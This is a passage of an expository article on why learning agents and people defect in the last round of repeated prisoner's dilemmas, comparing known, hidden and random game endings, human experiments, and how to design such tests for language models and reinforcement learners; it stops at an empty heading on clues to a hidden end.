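# Last-round defection by learning agents when the end of the game is known or hidden

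## The repeated dilemma, the last round and what an agent can know about it

In last-round defection, an agent cooperates with its partner for most of a repeated game and then exploits the partner in the final round, when the partner can no longer respond. People do this, and so can learning agents, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Experimenters who want to prevent it usually keep the number of rounds secret or decide at random after each round whether to play another. How well either method works depends on the game's payoffs and on what the agent can find out about the game's length.

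### One round of the dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, so neither knows the other's choice. The points below are what Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, call the "conventional values" of the game. Each cell lists the agent's points first and its partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
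|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection gives the agent more points in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that players need to know only their own payoffs to reason this way, and nothing about the other player's aims or intelligence. Yet if both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

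Other payoffs give the same dilemma as long as they keep the same order. Most work on repeated play also requires that steady cooperation beat taking turns at exploiting each other. The payoffs here meet that condition, since a player who alternates between 5 and 0 averages only 2.5.

The public goods game extends the conflict to a group. Each of *n* players may put an endowment into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor *m*, greater than 1 but less than *n*, and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. A contributor gets back only *m*/*n* of each unit contributed, so each player earns most by keeping the endowment (the equivalent of defecting), while the group earns most when everyone contributes.

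### Why repetition can sustain cooperation

In the first experiment on the dilemma, early in 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician John Nash commented on their draft report, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his few sentences contain a good part of the later theory. He distinguished games of fixed length from games that go on indefinitely, and he doubted that human players could reason backwards through a hundred moves.

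Repetition matters because a player who defects in one round may lose the partner's cooperation in later ones. A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that specifies a move for every possible history of play, so it can make cooperation depend on how the partner has behaved. Two such strategies are very common in this field. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger also starts by cooperating, but after the partner defects once, it defects for the rest of the game.

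Grim trigger and tit-for-tat both deter defection only through later rounds. Suppose an agent has been cooperating with a partner that plays grim trigger. If it defects, it gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3), but in every later round it can get at most 1 point instead of 3. One later round cancels the gain, and a second makes defection a net loss. Tit-for-tat punishes more mildly. An agent that defects once and then returns to cooperating gets 5 and then 0, for a total of 5, while continued cooperation would have earned 6.

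Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, in which programs played the repeated dilemma against one another. Rapoport and colleagues argue that people have read too much into these wins. When they rescored the first tournament as a two-stage competition, over every possible division of the entries into three groups, tit-for-tat won only 11% of the time, and another program won 30%. Tit-for-tat can also never finish a match ahead of its partner, so there is little reason to treat it as the right way to play. It is still a very convenient test partner because it is simple and, like grim trigger, its moves don't depend on how many rounds remain. An agent that has cooperated throughout can count on tit-for-tat to cooperate in the last round, and can defect in that round without any consequence.

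### What a last-round defection earns

The table below gives an agent's total over ten rounds for four plans of play. In one column the partner plays tit-for-tat to the end. In the other it plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defects in the tenth, whatever the agent has done.

| Agent's plan over ten rounds | Partner plays tit-for-tat throughout | Partner defects in round ten regardless |
|---|---|---|
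| Cooperate in all ten | 30 | 27 |
| Defect in round ten only | 32 | 28 |
| Defect in rounds nine and ten | 30 | 30 |
| Defect in all ten | 14 | 14 |

Against tit-for-tat, an agent that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth gets 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout, and no other plan does better. Its partner gets 27. The gain is 2 points however long the game lasts, so it is easy to overlook in a 200-round match, where cooperating throughout earns 600. An agent that defects in the last round of every ten-round game still cooperates in nine moves out of ten, and a reader who sees only its average cooperation rate will think it a good partner.

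Defecting in round ten beats cooperating in round ten in both columns, 32 to 30 and 28 to 27. The agent does not have to form any view of its partner to see this, because the last round, taken alone, is simply the one-round game again. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, stress the point when they interpret their own tests: last-round defection is optimal whatever a player believes about the other. (Optimal here means that it earns the most points. An agent that also cares about its partner's points may have good reason to cooperate to the end.)

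Whether an agent should also defect in round nine depends on what it expects its partner to do in round ten. If the partner will keep playing tit-for-tat, defecting in both rounds leaves the agent with 30 points instead of the 32 it would get by defecting only in round ten. If the partner will defect in round ten anyway, defecting in both rounds gives the agent 30 points instead of 28. With these payoffs, and a partner sure to cooperate in round nine, early defection raises the agent's expected score only if the partner is more likely than not, in the agent's estimate, to defect in round ten regardless.

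Backward induction is the method of solving a game from its last round to its first. Both players defect in round ten because no rounds follow it. Each knows the other will do this, so nothing done in round nine can affect round ten, and both defect in round nine too. The same argument applies to round eight, and so on back to the first round. This spread of defection from the last round to earlier ones, as each player anticipates the other's defection, is called unravelling. If it reaches the first round, each player gets 10 points instead of the 30 they could both have had.

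The steps are valid, but the premises are strong. Each player must be rational, know that the other is rational, know that the other knows this, and so on for as many layers as there are rounds. A small doubt can stop the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1982 result by David Kreps and colleagues that if a rational player gives some probability to the partner's being a tit-for-tat player, there are equilibria (pairs of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone) where defection begins only close to the end. The entry also mentions a stranger assumption, that each player must still be certain the other will defect on the next move even after a long run of mutual cooperation.

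So an agent that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth is doing what a self-interested agent should do against a partner likely to keep cooperating. Its nine cooperative rounds are not evidence that it misunderstood the game. If an agent also cooperates in round ten, knowing that it is the last, its behavior needs a different explanation, because it would have earned more points by defecting whatever its partner did.

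Cooperation can also unravel without anyone reasoning backwards. A forum post, *How do we really escape Prisoners’ Dilemmas?*, describes how this can happen through selection. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a variant that detects the last round and defects in it scores higher and takes over. Once it is common, a variant that defects in the last two rounds has the advantage, and then one that defects in the last three. Cooperation could unravel in the same way among agents that adapt to each other through trial and error, even if none of them represents what the others know.

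### Known, hidden and random ends

All of this assumes an agent that can tell which round is the last. Three ending rules differ on exactly this.

In a game with a **known end**, the experimenter fixes the number of rounds and the agent either reads the number or can observe it, so backward induction applies in full. Papers in this field often call this a "finite horizon". *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines it as a game that lasts a known number of rounds.

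With a **hidden end**, the experimenter fixes the number of rounds or draws it in advance, but does not tell the agent what it is. In one comparison, Pal and colleagues had language models play ten rounds and told them either that the game would last exactly ten rounds (a known end) or that it would last at least ten (a hidden end).

With a **random end**, the game stops after each round with a set probability, which the agent may or may not know. Once play reaches a round, the chance that it is the last is the stopping chance *h*, and the chance that another follows is the continuation probability δ, equal to 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.1, the game lasts ten rounds on average, but the expected number of remaining rounds is the same in round ten as in round one. Notation varies between papers, so it helps to check which probability a number refers to. Pal and colleagues write *w* for the chance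 of stopping, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses *p* for the chance of going on.

Every match in the first of Axelrod's two tournaments ran for 200 rounds. In the second, he let chance determine match length. Rapoport and colleagues report that he did this to minimise end-game effects.

An agent may be unable to tell a hidden end from a random one while playing, but the two can lead to defection in different ways. With a hidden end, the last round is fixed in advance, and the experimenter or the software knows which one it is. The agent may also find out, from a counter left in its input or from having played many games of the same length. A clock here means any observation from which an agent can tell how much of the game remains. If chance really decides after each round whether the game ends, no one knows that a round is the last until both players have moved, so that information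 cannot leak. But each round still carries the risk *h* of being the last, and if that risk is high enough, an agent has reason to defect from the start.

Hiding the exact number of rounds may also not be enough to prevent backward induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Gregory Kavka (1983) with the observation that the argument needs only an upper bound on the game's length that both players know, and that each knows the other knows. Both would defect if play reached that bound, and the argument runs back from there as before. An agent told that a game will last "up to twenty rounds" therefore faces a hidden end in the sense used here, but two perfectly rational players could still reason back to defecting in every round.

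### Two kinds of learning agent

Learning agents differ in how they come to know that an end is near, and hiding it from them means different things in practice.

A reinforcement learner adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase the reward it collects over an episode, which is one complete play of the game. It may play many thousands of episodes. Suppose that each lasts ten rounds, that the partner plays tit-for-tat, and that the learner's input includes the round number. Defecting in round four earns 5 points but reduces the rewards in later rounds, whereas defecting in round ten earns 5 points and there are no later rounds to affect. The training procedure therefore credits the two moves differently, and over enough episodes the learner comes to cooperate in round four and defect in round ten. It can learn this without being told the length of the game or having a concept of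 an ending.

A learner that sees only the moves of the previous round, and not the round number, cannot treat round ten differently from round four when the same moves preceded both. A learner with enough memory to count rounds can still tell when the game will end if every episode has the same length. To hide the end from a reinforcement learner, the experimenter therefore has to control what the learner observes and how episode lengths vary during training.

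A language model has usually finished training before it is tested. It may play the game only once, and it learns about the ending from a sentence in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Changing that sentence can alter its play immediately. The model may also draw on its training text, which, as Pal and colleagues note, includes the published literature on the prisoner's dilemma. That literature contains tit-for-tat, Axelrod's tournaments and the standard proof that rational players defect throughout a game of known length. To reduce such associations, Pal and colleagues left out the usual vocabulary and called the two moves L and R, but the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are still a strong hint to anyone who has read the literature. When a language model defects in round ten of ten, the move looks the same whether the model has worked out that the other player can no longer respond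 or is reproducing a textbook answer.

Both descriptions can fit a single system, since developers also train language models by reinforcement, sometimes on games like these. When tested, such a model could draw on both what it learned from text about last rounds and what it learned from playing them.

Anyone who hides the end of a game from an agent should ask whether this reduces exploitation, and also whether it changes the agent's disposition or only keeps the agent from recognising the last round. Two agents could both cooperate in every round under a hidden end, even though one would cooperate in a last round it recognised and the other would defect. Their records would be identical, and further games with a hidden end might never distinguish them. Leaving the game's length out of the prompt cannot change the disposition of a language model whose training is over. The case is less clear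 for a reinforcement learner trained under a hidden end, because that training shaped its behaviour. Experiments are needed to find out how it would act once it knew which round was last.

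## What each ending rule gives agents reason to do, and what people do

The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are enough to work out what an agent that cares only about its own points should do under each ending rule. In laboratory experiments with all three rules, people depart from these benchmarks in fairly regular ways.

### A known end

In a ten-round game, the induction starts in round ten, where both players defect and get 1 point each. They do this whatever happened earlier, so round ten adds the same 1 point to every outcome of round nine. The payoffs for round nine, including that point, are as follows.

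| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **Agent defects** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting still gives the agent more in both columns, 6 instead of 4 and 2 instead of 1. In round eight, the two remaining rounds add 2 points to every cell, and in round one, the nine later rounds add 9. Adding the same number to every cell does not change which move earns more, so the players defect in all ten rounds.

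A self-interested agent should do this against a partner who reasons the same way. But Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) point out in *Facing the Grim Truth* that if the partner plays grim trigger to the end, the agent should defect only in the last round. The same is true against tit-for-tat.

### A random end

Suppose again that the partner plays grim trigger, but that another round now follows each round with probability δ. If the agent always cooperates, it earns 3 points a round for an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds. If it defects at once, it earns 5 points now and 1 point in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

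3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. For other payoffs, the threshold is the gain from defecting on a cooperator (here 5 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoff for doing so and the payoff for mutual defection (here 5 − 1). Equivalently, defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good if the agent expects an average of at least one more round, which is the case when δ is 0.5 or higher.

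With a constant δ, the agent faces the same decision in every round, so if it should cooperate in round one, it should also cooperate in round thirty. The benchmark for a random end therefore has no drop in cooperation near the end.

The threshold of 0.5 is a minimum, and the δ needed to make cooperation worthwhile depends on the partner's strategy. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that defects once and then returns to cooperating gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so it gains unless δ is at least 2/3. If the agent thinks its partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect throughout, starting with cooperation is worthwhile only when δ is at least 0.6. Two players who both expect defection have no reason to cooperate at any δ.

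Some economists doubt that a laboratory can produce a truly random end. Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, report an objection by Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich (1997): participants know that the experimenter can't go on forever, so backward induction still applies. Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, grants that participants may think this way, but replies that raising δ should still raise their expectation of further play. The objection also applies to software. If a program stops at random but never runs past round 100, and both players know this, they can reason backwards from round 100.

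### A hidden end within a known range

Suppose the experimenter draws the game's length in advance, with every length from 7 to 15 rounds equally likely, and both players know the range but not the draw. The game can't end before round 7. From then on, when players are in round *t*, 16 − *t* lengths are still possible and the game ends that round under only one of them, so the stopping chance is 1/(16 − *t*).

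Kavka's point about upper bounds applies here. If two players fully trust each other's rationality, not knowing which round will be the last gives them no reason to cooperate. In round fourteen they don't know whether another round will follow, but they know that both would defect in it. They have no future cooperation to protect, so they defect in round fourteen too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

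Against a grim-trigger partner who doesn't foresee the end, however, defecting now is better than waiting one round to defect only if the stopping chance *h* exceeds one half. Defecting now earns 2 extra points in this round. Waiting earns 4 extra points in the next round (5 instead of 1), but that round occurs only with probability 1 − *h*. After that, the two plans earn the same. The expected advantage of defecting now is therefore 2 − 4(1 − *h*), or 4*h* − 2.

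| Round | Share of games that reach it | Stopping chance | Advantage of defecting now over waiting one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 in 9 | 1/9 | −1.56 |
| 10 | 6 in 9 | 1/6 | −1.33 |
| 13 | 3 in 9 | 1/3 | −0.67 |
| 14 | 2 in 9 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 in 9 | 1 | +2 |

Defecting earns the agent strictly more on average than cooperating only in round fifteen, which one game in nine reaches. In round fourteen, the agent earns 5.5 points on average either way. So an agent that would defect in the last round of every game with a known end should, if it reasons well, cooperate to the end in at least seven of nine games here, even though it is just as self-interested.

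Defection pays against this partner only if the stopping chance is above one half, but a chance that high isn't always enough. For example, a game might last ten rounds with probability 0.6 and twenty rounds otherwise. In round ten the stopping chance is 0.6, yet defecting there earns an average of 9 points from that round on, while cooperating through round nineteen and defecting in round twenty earns 15.8. The agent should wait, because a game that continues past round ten will last ten more rounds. Defecting as soon as the stopping chance passes one half is safe when that chance never falls as the game goes on, as with a uniform draw. If the players don't know the range of possible lengths, the best choice depends on what they believe about it.

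### Why self-interested players may still cooperate

In theory, agents can have reason to cooperate even when they know when the game will end. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that a small chance that the partner is a tit-for-tat player can delay defection until close to the end. According to the summary in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), doubt about the partner's true payoffs can also sustain cooperation for a number of rounds.

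Cooperation here depends on reputation. If a self-interested partner defects in round two, it reveals its type, and by backward induction both players defect from then on, earning 1 point a round. If it cooperates, it gives up 2 points in that round but leaves the agent unsure of its type, so both may go on earning 3 points a round. A self-interested partner therefore has reason to imitate tit-for-tat while many rounds remain. The agent can work this out, so it has reason to cooperate early on even if it is fairly sure that the partner is self-interested. Near the end, too few rounds remain for the reputation to be worth keeping.

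Embrey and colleagues compare games using a simpler calculation, which shows roughly how little doubt is needed. Suppose both players choose between grim trigger and defecting throughout a ten-round game. Against a grim-trigger partner, grim trigger earns 30 points and constant defection earns 14. Against a constant defector, grim trigger earns 9 and constant defection earns 10. The agent therefore does better with grim trigger if it believes there is more than a 1 in 17 chance that its partner is playing it too. In a four-round game, the chance must be more than 1 in 5, because the possible loss is still one point but there are fewer rounds in which to benefit. The calculation leaves out the still better plan of switching to defection in the last round, so it explains why players might start by cooperating but not how they finish.

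Embrey and colleagues also mention Roy Radner's 1986 suggestion that players may be content to come close to their highest possible payoff. With 2 points at stake in a long game, such a player might not bother to defect.

Abraham Neyman's *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* (1999) bears more directly on hidden ends. Suppose both players nearly always know the exact length, but aren't sure that the other knows it, or that the other knows they know it, and so on through the layers that backward induction requires. Neyman proved that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the length is enough to make cooperation possible in equilibrium. The players can't have a commonly known upper bound on the length in such a game, because they could then reason backward from it. So whether a last possible round is common knowledge can matter more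 than how uncertain the players are about the length.

### People who know which round is last

*End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986) examines what people do at a known end after plenty of practice. Thirty-five first-year economics and business students each played 25 ten-round games for money. They sat in separate rooms, gave their moves by intercom, and wrote down their reasons. Each believed they faced a new opponent in every game.

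In the third game, only six of eighteen pairs managed at least four consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation followed by defection to the end. By the last five games, nearly all did. The students first learned to cooperate, and then learned to stop cooperating shortly before the end. Selten and Stoecker see this order as evidence against the reputation argument, because fully rational players should show the later pattern from their first game.

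Students also planned to defect earlier as they played more games. The average round in which they intended to defect first fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth, counting students who intended never to defect as round eleven. When the opponent defected first, the experimenters had to infer the student's intention from written reasons and stated expectations. Students played only within their own group, and the groups differed a good deal. By the last game, one group averaged 5.5 while another still averaged 9.0.

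Selten and Stoecker explain the shift as unravelling by trial and error, without backward induction. In their model, a player whose opponent defected earlier, or in the same round, may plan to defect one round earlier in the next game. A player who defected first may plan to defect one round later, since the opponent might have cooperated a little longer. Only 21 of 585 observed reactions went in a direction that the model rules out.

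Other experiments seemed to contradict this, because first defections came later as players gained experience. Embrey and colleagues reanalysed data from five earlier studies, with 340 participants, and ran a new experiment in which students played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. They found two kinds of learning that move the average round of first defection in opposite directions. Beginners switch between cooperation and defection, and gradually settle on cooperating until a chosen round and defecting from then on, which removes many early defections. Players who have settled on such a plan learn to start defecting earlier. In the eight-round games with the milder temptation to defect, cooperation in the first round rose to nearly 90%, while cooperation in the last round kept falling.

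The new experiment also tested the calculation about grim trigger and constant defection. One group played four rounds with mild temptation, and another played eight rounds with strong temptation. The payoffs were chosen so that starting to cooperate required about the same confidence in the partner in both groups, roughly 40%. First-round cooperation was also about the same in both groups, mostly between 40% and 60%. If people cooperated in longer games because they found it harder to reason back through more rounds, the eight-round group should have cooperated more.

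It isn't clear that unravelling ever finishes. In simulations by Embrey and colleagues, based on the learning they observed, cooperation declines very slowly and remains substantial after long experience when the payoffs favour it. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection came earlier in the game over the first several days, then stabilised after about a week. About 40% of the players behaved as "resilient cooperators", who held out against unravelling, so even after hundreds of games not everyone converges on the backward-induction solution.

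### People who don't know which round is last

Dal Bó made the cleanest comparison between a known and a random end, using 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In some sessions the students knew that a game would last one, two or four rounds. In the others, someone rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone after each round, with δ set at 0, 0.5 or 0.75 to give the same expected lengths. No two students played each other twice. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves in the longest games, after the first three games of practice.

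| Round | Known end, four rounds | Random end, δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6 | 46.2 |
| 2 | 21.6 | 40.8 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 34.6 |

Cooperation in the known last round was about as low as in single-round games, where it was 9% to 10%. The random end produced more cooperation in every round, including the first, when both groups could expect the same number of rounds to come. Still, fewer than half the moves under the random end were cooperative, even though δ was well above the threshold.

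Dal Bó also tested whether the threshold itself matters by running two sets of payoffs with δ at 0.5. The formula given earlier puts the threshold at 0.54 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set, where δ was just below the threshold, and in 19% with the second, where it was just above.

Hidden ends have been studied much less, partly because, as Dal Bó complains, the experimenter can't control what players believe about the length. Normann and Wallace included one in an experiment at Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London. Eighty students each played a single long game, with ten pairs per ending rule. One group was told that the game would last 22 rounds. A second was told that it would last at least 22, and it actually lasted 28. For the other two groups, each round from the 22nd on would lead to another with probability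 1/6 in one group and 5/6 in the other. The last column below is calculated from their totals by subtraction.

| Ending rule | Cooperation in rounds 1–19 | Cooperation in rounds 20–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Known end | 44% | 27% |
| Hidden end | 49% | 67% |
| Random end, δ = 1/6 from round 22 | 62% | 48% |
| Random end, δ = 5/6 from round 22 | 62% | 55% |

Only the known end led to a significant endgame drop in cooperation. Over all 22 rounds, cooperation was 42% with the known end, 51% with the hidden end and about 60% with the random ends, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Whether δ was 1/6 or 5/6 did not matter either, although for these payoffs cooperation should be possible only with the higher value.

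This is weak evidence that ending rules make no difference to overall cooperation. With only ten pairs per rule, and cooperation ranging from 1 move out of 44 in one pair to all 44 in another, a gap of ten points could easily have gone undetected. There is also little evidence here about the last round of a hidden-end game, because Normann and Wallace analysed only the first 22 rounds and the hidden game ran for six more. Their participants knew that rounds 20 and 21 couldn't be the last, so the 67% comes mostly from rounds when they knew the game would continue.

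Experience may explain part of the difference from Dal Bó's results, because Normann and Wallace's students played only one game and couldn't apply what they learned about endings to another. In their second and third games, Dal Bó's students cooperated about equally often under both rules (roughly 28% with the random end at δ = 0.75 and 30% with the known four rounds). In the fourth and fifth games, cooperation was 33% and 47% with the random end, and about 25% in both games with the known end.

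How an experimenter produces a random end can also affect how people play. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several methods that give future rounds the same weight, and found more defection and less use of grim trigger when players expected longer interactions. Guaranteeing a minimum number of rounds, as Normann and Wallace did, is convenient for collecting data but can therefore change players' behavior.

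### Guessing when the end will come

In the benchmark for a constant stopping chance, no round is better than another for a first defection. Duffy and colleagues tested this by removing nearly every other reason to defect late. Their participants, 100 students and 149 online workers, played 24 games against a computer and knew both δ and that the computer played grim trigger. The payoffs put the threshold at exactly 0.5, so the right policy was to cooperate throughout when δ was 0.67 or 0.7 and to defect throughout when it was 0.4 or less.

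Many participants instead cooperated for a while and then defected for the rest of the game. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing" and attribute it to a form of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an end is more likely because it hasn't come yet. At least once, 78% of the students and 69% of the online workers did this. It became more common with practice, rising among students from 10% of games in the first half of the session to 14% in the second.

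Some of this may be error. More than half the students also cooperated at least once after defecting, which can never raise a player's payoff against grim trigger. But such errors became rarer with practice, while attempts to time the end became more common. In an earlier version of the paper, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) estimated that cooperation among the students was 19 percentage points lower in round four than in round one, holding δ and previous defections constant. The fall was 29 points among students who did well on a test of reflective thinking, and 10 points, which was not statistically significant, among the others. It seems that the better reasoners knew that defecting in the last round raises their payoff and tried to guess which round would be the last.

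When the end is hidden, such a player still wants to defect in the last round but times it less accurately, and defecting too early can do more damage than defecting in the last round. In a ten-round game against a grim-trigger partner, a player who knows the length and defects in round ten leaves 19 of the pair's 20 moves cooperative. A player who wrongly guesses that round seven is the last, and keeps defecting once the partner retaliates, leaves only 13. A player who guesses too late, or waits for a signal that never comes, leaves all 20.

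A hidden end should therefore reduce defection in the final round, because players will guess different end points and many will guess too late. Its effect on overall cooperation depends on how many players guess too early, which the human evidence doesn't settle. If the pattern Dal Bó found with random ends also holds for hidden ones, the benefit should be larger among players with enough practice to exploit a known end, and an experiment with beginners may find little difference.

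## Ways to hide the end and the clues that reveal it

How well an agent can guess the end of a game depends on what the designer tells it and what it can work out. The wording of the rules is easy to control, but clues such as a round counter, a familiar round number or a habit from training are easier to overlook. Any of these can reveal an end that the designer left out of the rules.

### What to tell the agent about length

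The simplest way to hide the end is to say nothing about the game's length. The prompt in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tells a language model that it is playing "repeatedly" with one other player, lists the rounds so far and asks for its next action. The agent has to guess the length, and the experimenter doesn't know its guess. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), models set quantities in a market game. Some prompts told them to consider only the present round, and others gave a number of rounds. Without either instruction, the models acted as if they were "randomly interpolating between myopic and long-term play". Their play became unstable and varied a good deal from model to model.

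Telling models nothing about the game's length also makes the results hard to score. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every game ran for 15 rounds, and the prompt showed the current round number but nothing about the length. The paper's first version wrongly described a hidden length drawn from between 7 and 15 rounds, with a known upper bound, and compared the models' cooperation with the backward-induction benchmark. Cooperation stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 through round 15. The corrected version drops the benchmark because the models hadn't been told about a last round. It adds that cooperating can be an equilibrium if players are optimistic enough about further rounds, but the experiment can't show whether these models were. The error is also a good reason to check the ending rule in an experiment's code as well as its write-up.

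A designer can instead promise at least *n* rounds, as Normann and Wallace did with people and Pal and colleagues did with language models. The agent then knows that the game can't end before round *n*, so only from that round on is it unsure whether the current round is the last. An agent that knows nothing else may well think round *n* is the most likely end. If the experimenter does stop there, as Pal and colleagues did after promising at least ten rounds, the agent's guess is correct. Running games well past *n* costs more, but it makes the promise a less reliable clue to when the game will end.

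Drawing each game's length at random from a range keeps games short enough to budget for. An agent that knows the range knows the last possible round, and an agent that doesn't can learn the range by playing many games if it remembers them. Either way, there is little evidence about late play, because few games reach the last possible round.

When a game has a stated, constant chance of stopping after each round, the agent has nothing more to infer about when it will end, but may misread that chance. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), the written reasoning of Google's model Gemini correctly put the chance of the game ending after each round at 75% but gave an "expected duration of 4 rounds". The mean is actually 1.33 rounds; it would be 4 if the game had a 75% chance of continuing. The reasoning favored cooperation because it assumed several more rounds, but with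 the game's payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a 25% chance of continuing is too low to make cooperation worthwhile. A prompt that states the chance of stopping, the chance of continuing and the mean length makes this mistake less likely.

The program also needs a maximum game length. If each round has a 0.1 chance of being the last, a limit of 100 rounds cuts off only about one game in 38,000, so it does little harm if the agents don't know about it.

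Guaranteeing a minimum length and then stopping at random avoids very short games. An agent that knows the minimum can treat the guaranteed rounds as safe, then faces the same risk of the game ending in every later round. The guarantee makes the game longer, and much of that game provides little evidence about how the agent behaves when the end could come at any time. Fréchette and Yuksel's comparison suggests that the guarantee may also change how players behave.

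### What a random end costs

When each round has a 0.1 chance of being the last, games last ten rounds on average, but only about one in 26 lasts exactly ten. The standard deviation is √0.9/0.1, or about 9.5 rounds. 10% of games end after the first round, 27% end within three rounds, and 4% last longer than thirty. The table compares this with other stopping rules.

| Ending rule | Mean length | Standard deviation | Past rounds reread per game, on average |
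|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly ten rounds | 10 | 0 | 45 |
| 7 to 15 rounds, equally likely | 11 | 2.6 | 58 |
| Random end, *h* = 0.1 | 10 | 9.5 | 90 |
| Nine guaranteed rounds, then *h* = 0.1 | 19 | 9.5 | 216 |

The last column matters for language models whose prompt repeats the whole history in every round. Over a ten-round game, the model rereads 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 past rounds. Over a thirty-round game, it rereads 435, almost as many as in ten games of ten rounds. A random end with a mean length of ten rounds therefore doubles the expected amount of history to process, so a budget based on the mean length will be too small.

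The spread in lengths also makes runs harder to compare. With 20 games under each of two conditions, the difference between the two average lengths has a standard deviation of 3 rounds. For a pair that always cooperates, a chance difference of 3 rounds changes each player's average score by 9 points per game, while a last-round defection gains only 2.

Reporting points per round removes most of this noise, but the experimenter still has to decide how to average. Games longer than thirty rounds make up only 4% of games but 17% of all rounds, while the 27% of games that end within three rounds contain just 5% of rounds. Pooling all rounds therefore gives long games the most weight, whereas averaging game by game gives a one-round game as much weight as a forty-round game.

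A simple remedy is to draw one list of game lengths at random and use it for every condition. Differences in length then largely cancel out when the conditions are compared. Because the end of each game is now fixed in advance and hidden, rather than random, the program must keep the list from the agents.

Conditions can also differ in expected length by design. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compares games of exactly 50 rounds with games that have a 0.05 chance of ending after each round. The random-ending games last 20 rounds on average, and only 8% run past round 50. The experimenters repeated each pairing 20 times to allow for randomness, but the average length of 20 random-ending games still has a standard error of more than four rounds.

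In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), one prompt for a public goods game announces ten rounds, while another says the game continues with probability 0.8 after each round, for an average of five rounds. If play differs between conditions like these, the cause could be the ending rule or the expected length. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) avoids this problem by testing language models with Dal Bó's design, which matches the expected length across conditions.

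### How Melting Pot ends its episodes

Reinforcement learners often play in simulated worlds that move in many small time steps, with no clear rounds. Melting Pot, a standard test suite for groups of such agents, has used several ending rules. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced the suite in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, with a default of exactly 1,000 steps per episode. They noted that the end can change a player's incentives in one game, where apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby. A lone player has no reason to take the last apple in a patch, "except near the end of the episode".

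In most of the "in the Matrix" games in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), which include a prisoner's dilemma, an episode lasts at least 1,000 steps and then has a 0.1 chance of ending after every further 100. The mean length is therefore 2,000 steps, with a standard deviation of about 950. Players walk around collecting objects that stand for moves such as cooperating or defecting. When one player fires a beam at another, the objects they hold determine their payoffs. In the repeated two-player versions, trained agents usually interact more than 50 times per episode.

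Other games in the second version have different rules for ending. The one-shot version of rock-paper-scissors ends after the first interaction. A berry-planting game called Allelopathic Harvest always lasts 2,000 steps, and Boat Race consists of eight races of fixed duration. Hidden Agenda, in which a crew looks for an impostor, lasts up to 3,000 steps unless one side wins earlier. Interpreting a Melting Pot result therefore requires knowing the rule for that particular game. It also requires checking the training software, because PyTorch, a machine-learning library, includes a Melting Pot wrapper with an optional maximum number of steps. The limit is off by default, but turning it on can give a randomly ending game a fixed end.

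The ending rule is also only one influence on how much a learner cares about the future. Agapiou and colleagues trained all their agents with a discount rate of 0.99, so a reward counts about 1% less for every step of delay. A delay of 100 steps reduces its weight to 37%, while the random end leaves a 90% chance that the episode continues past the next 100-step check. Discounting probably matters much more for these agents than the risk of the episode ending.

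### Clues to a hidden end

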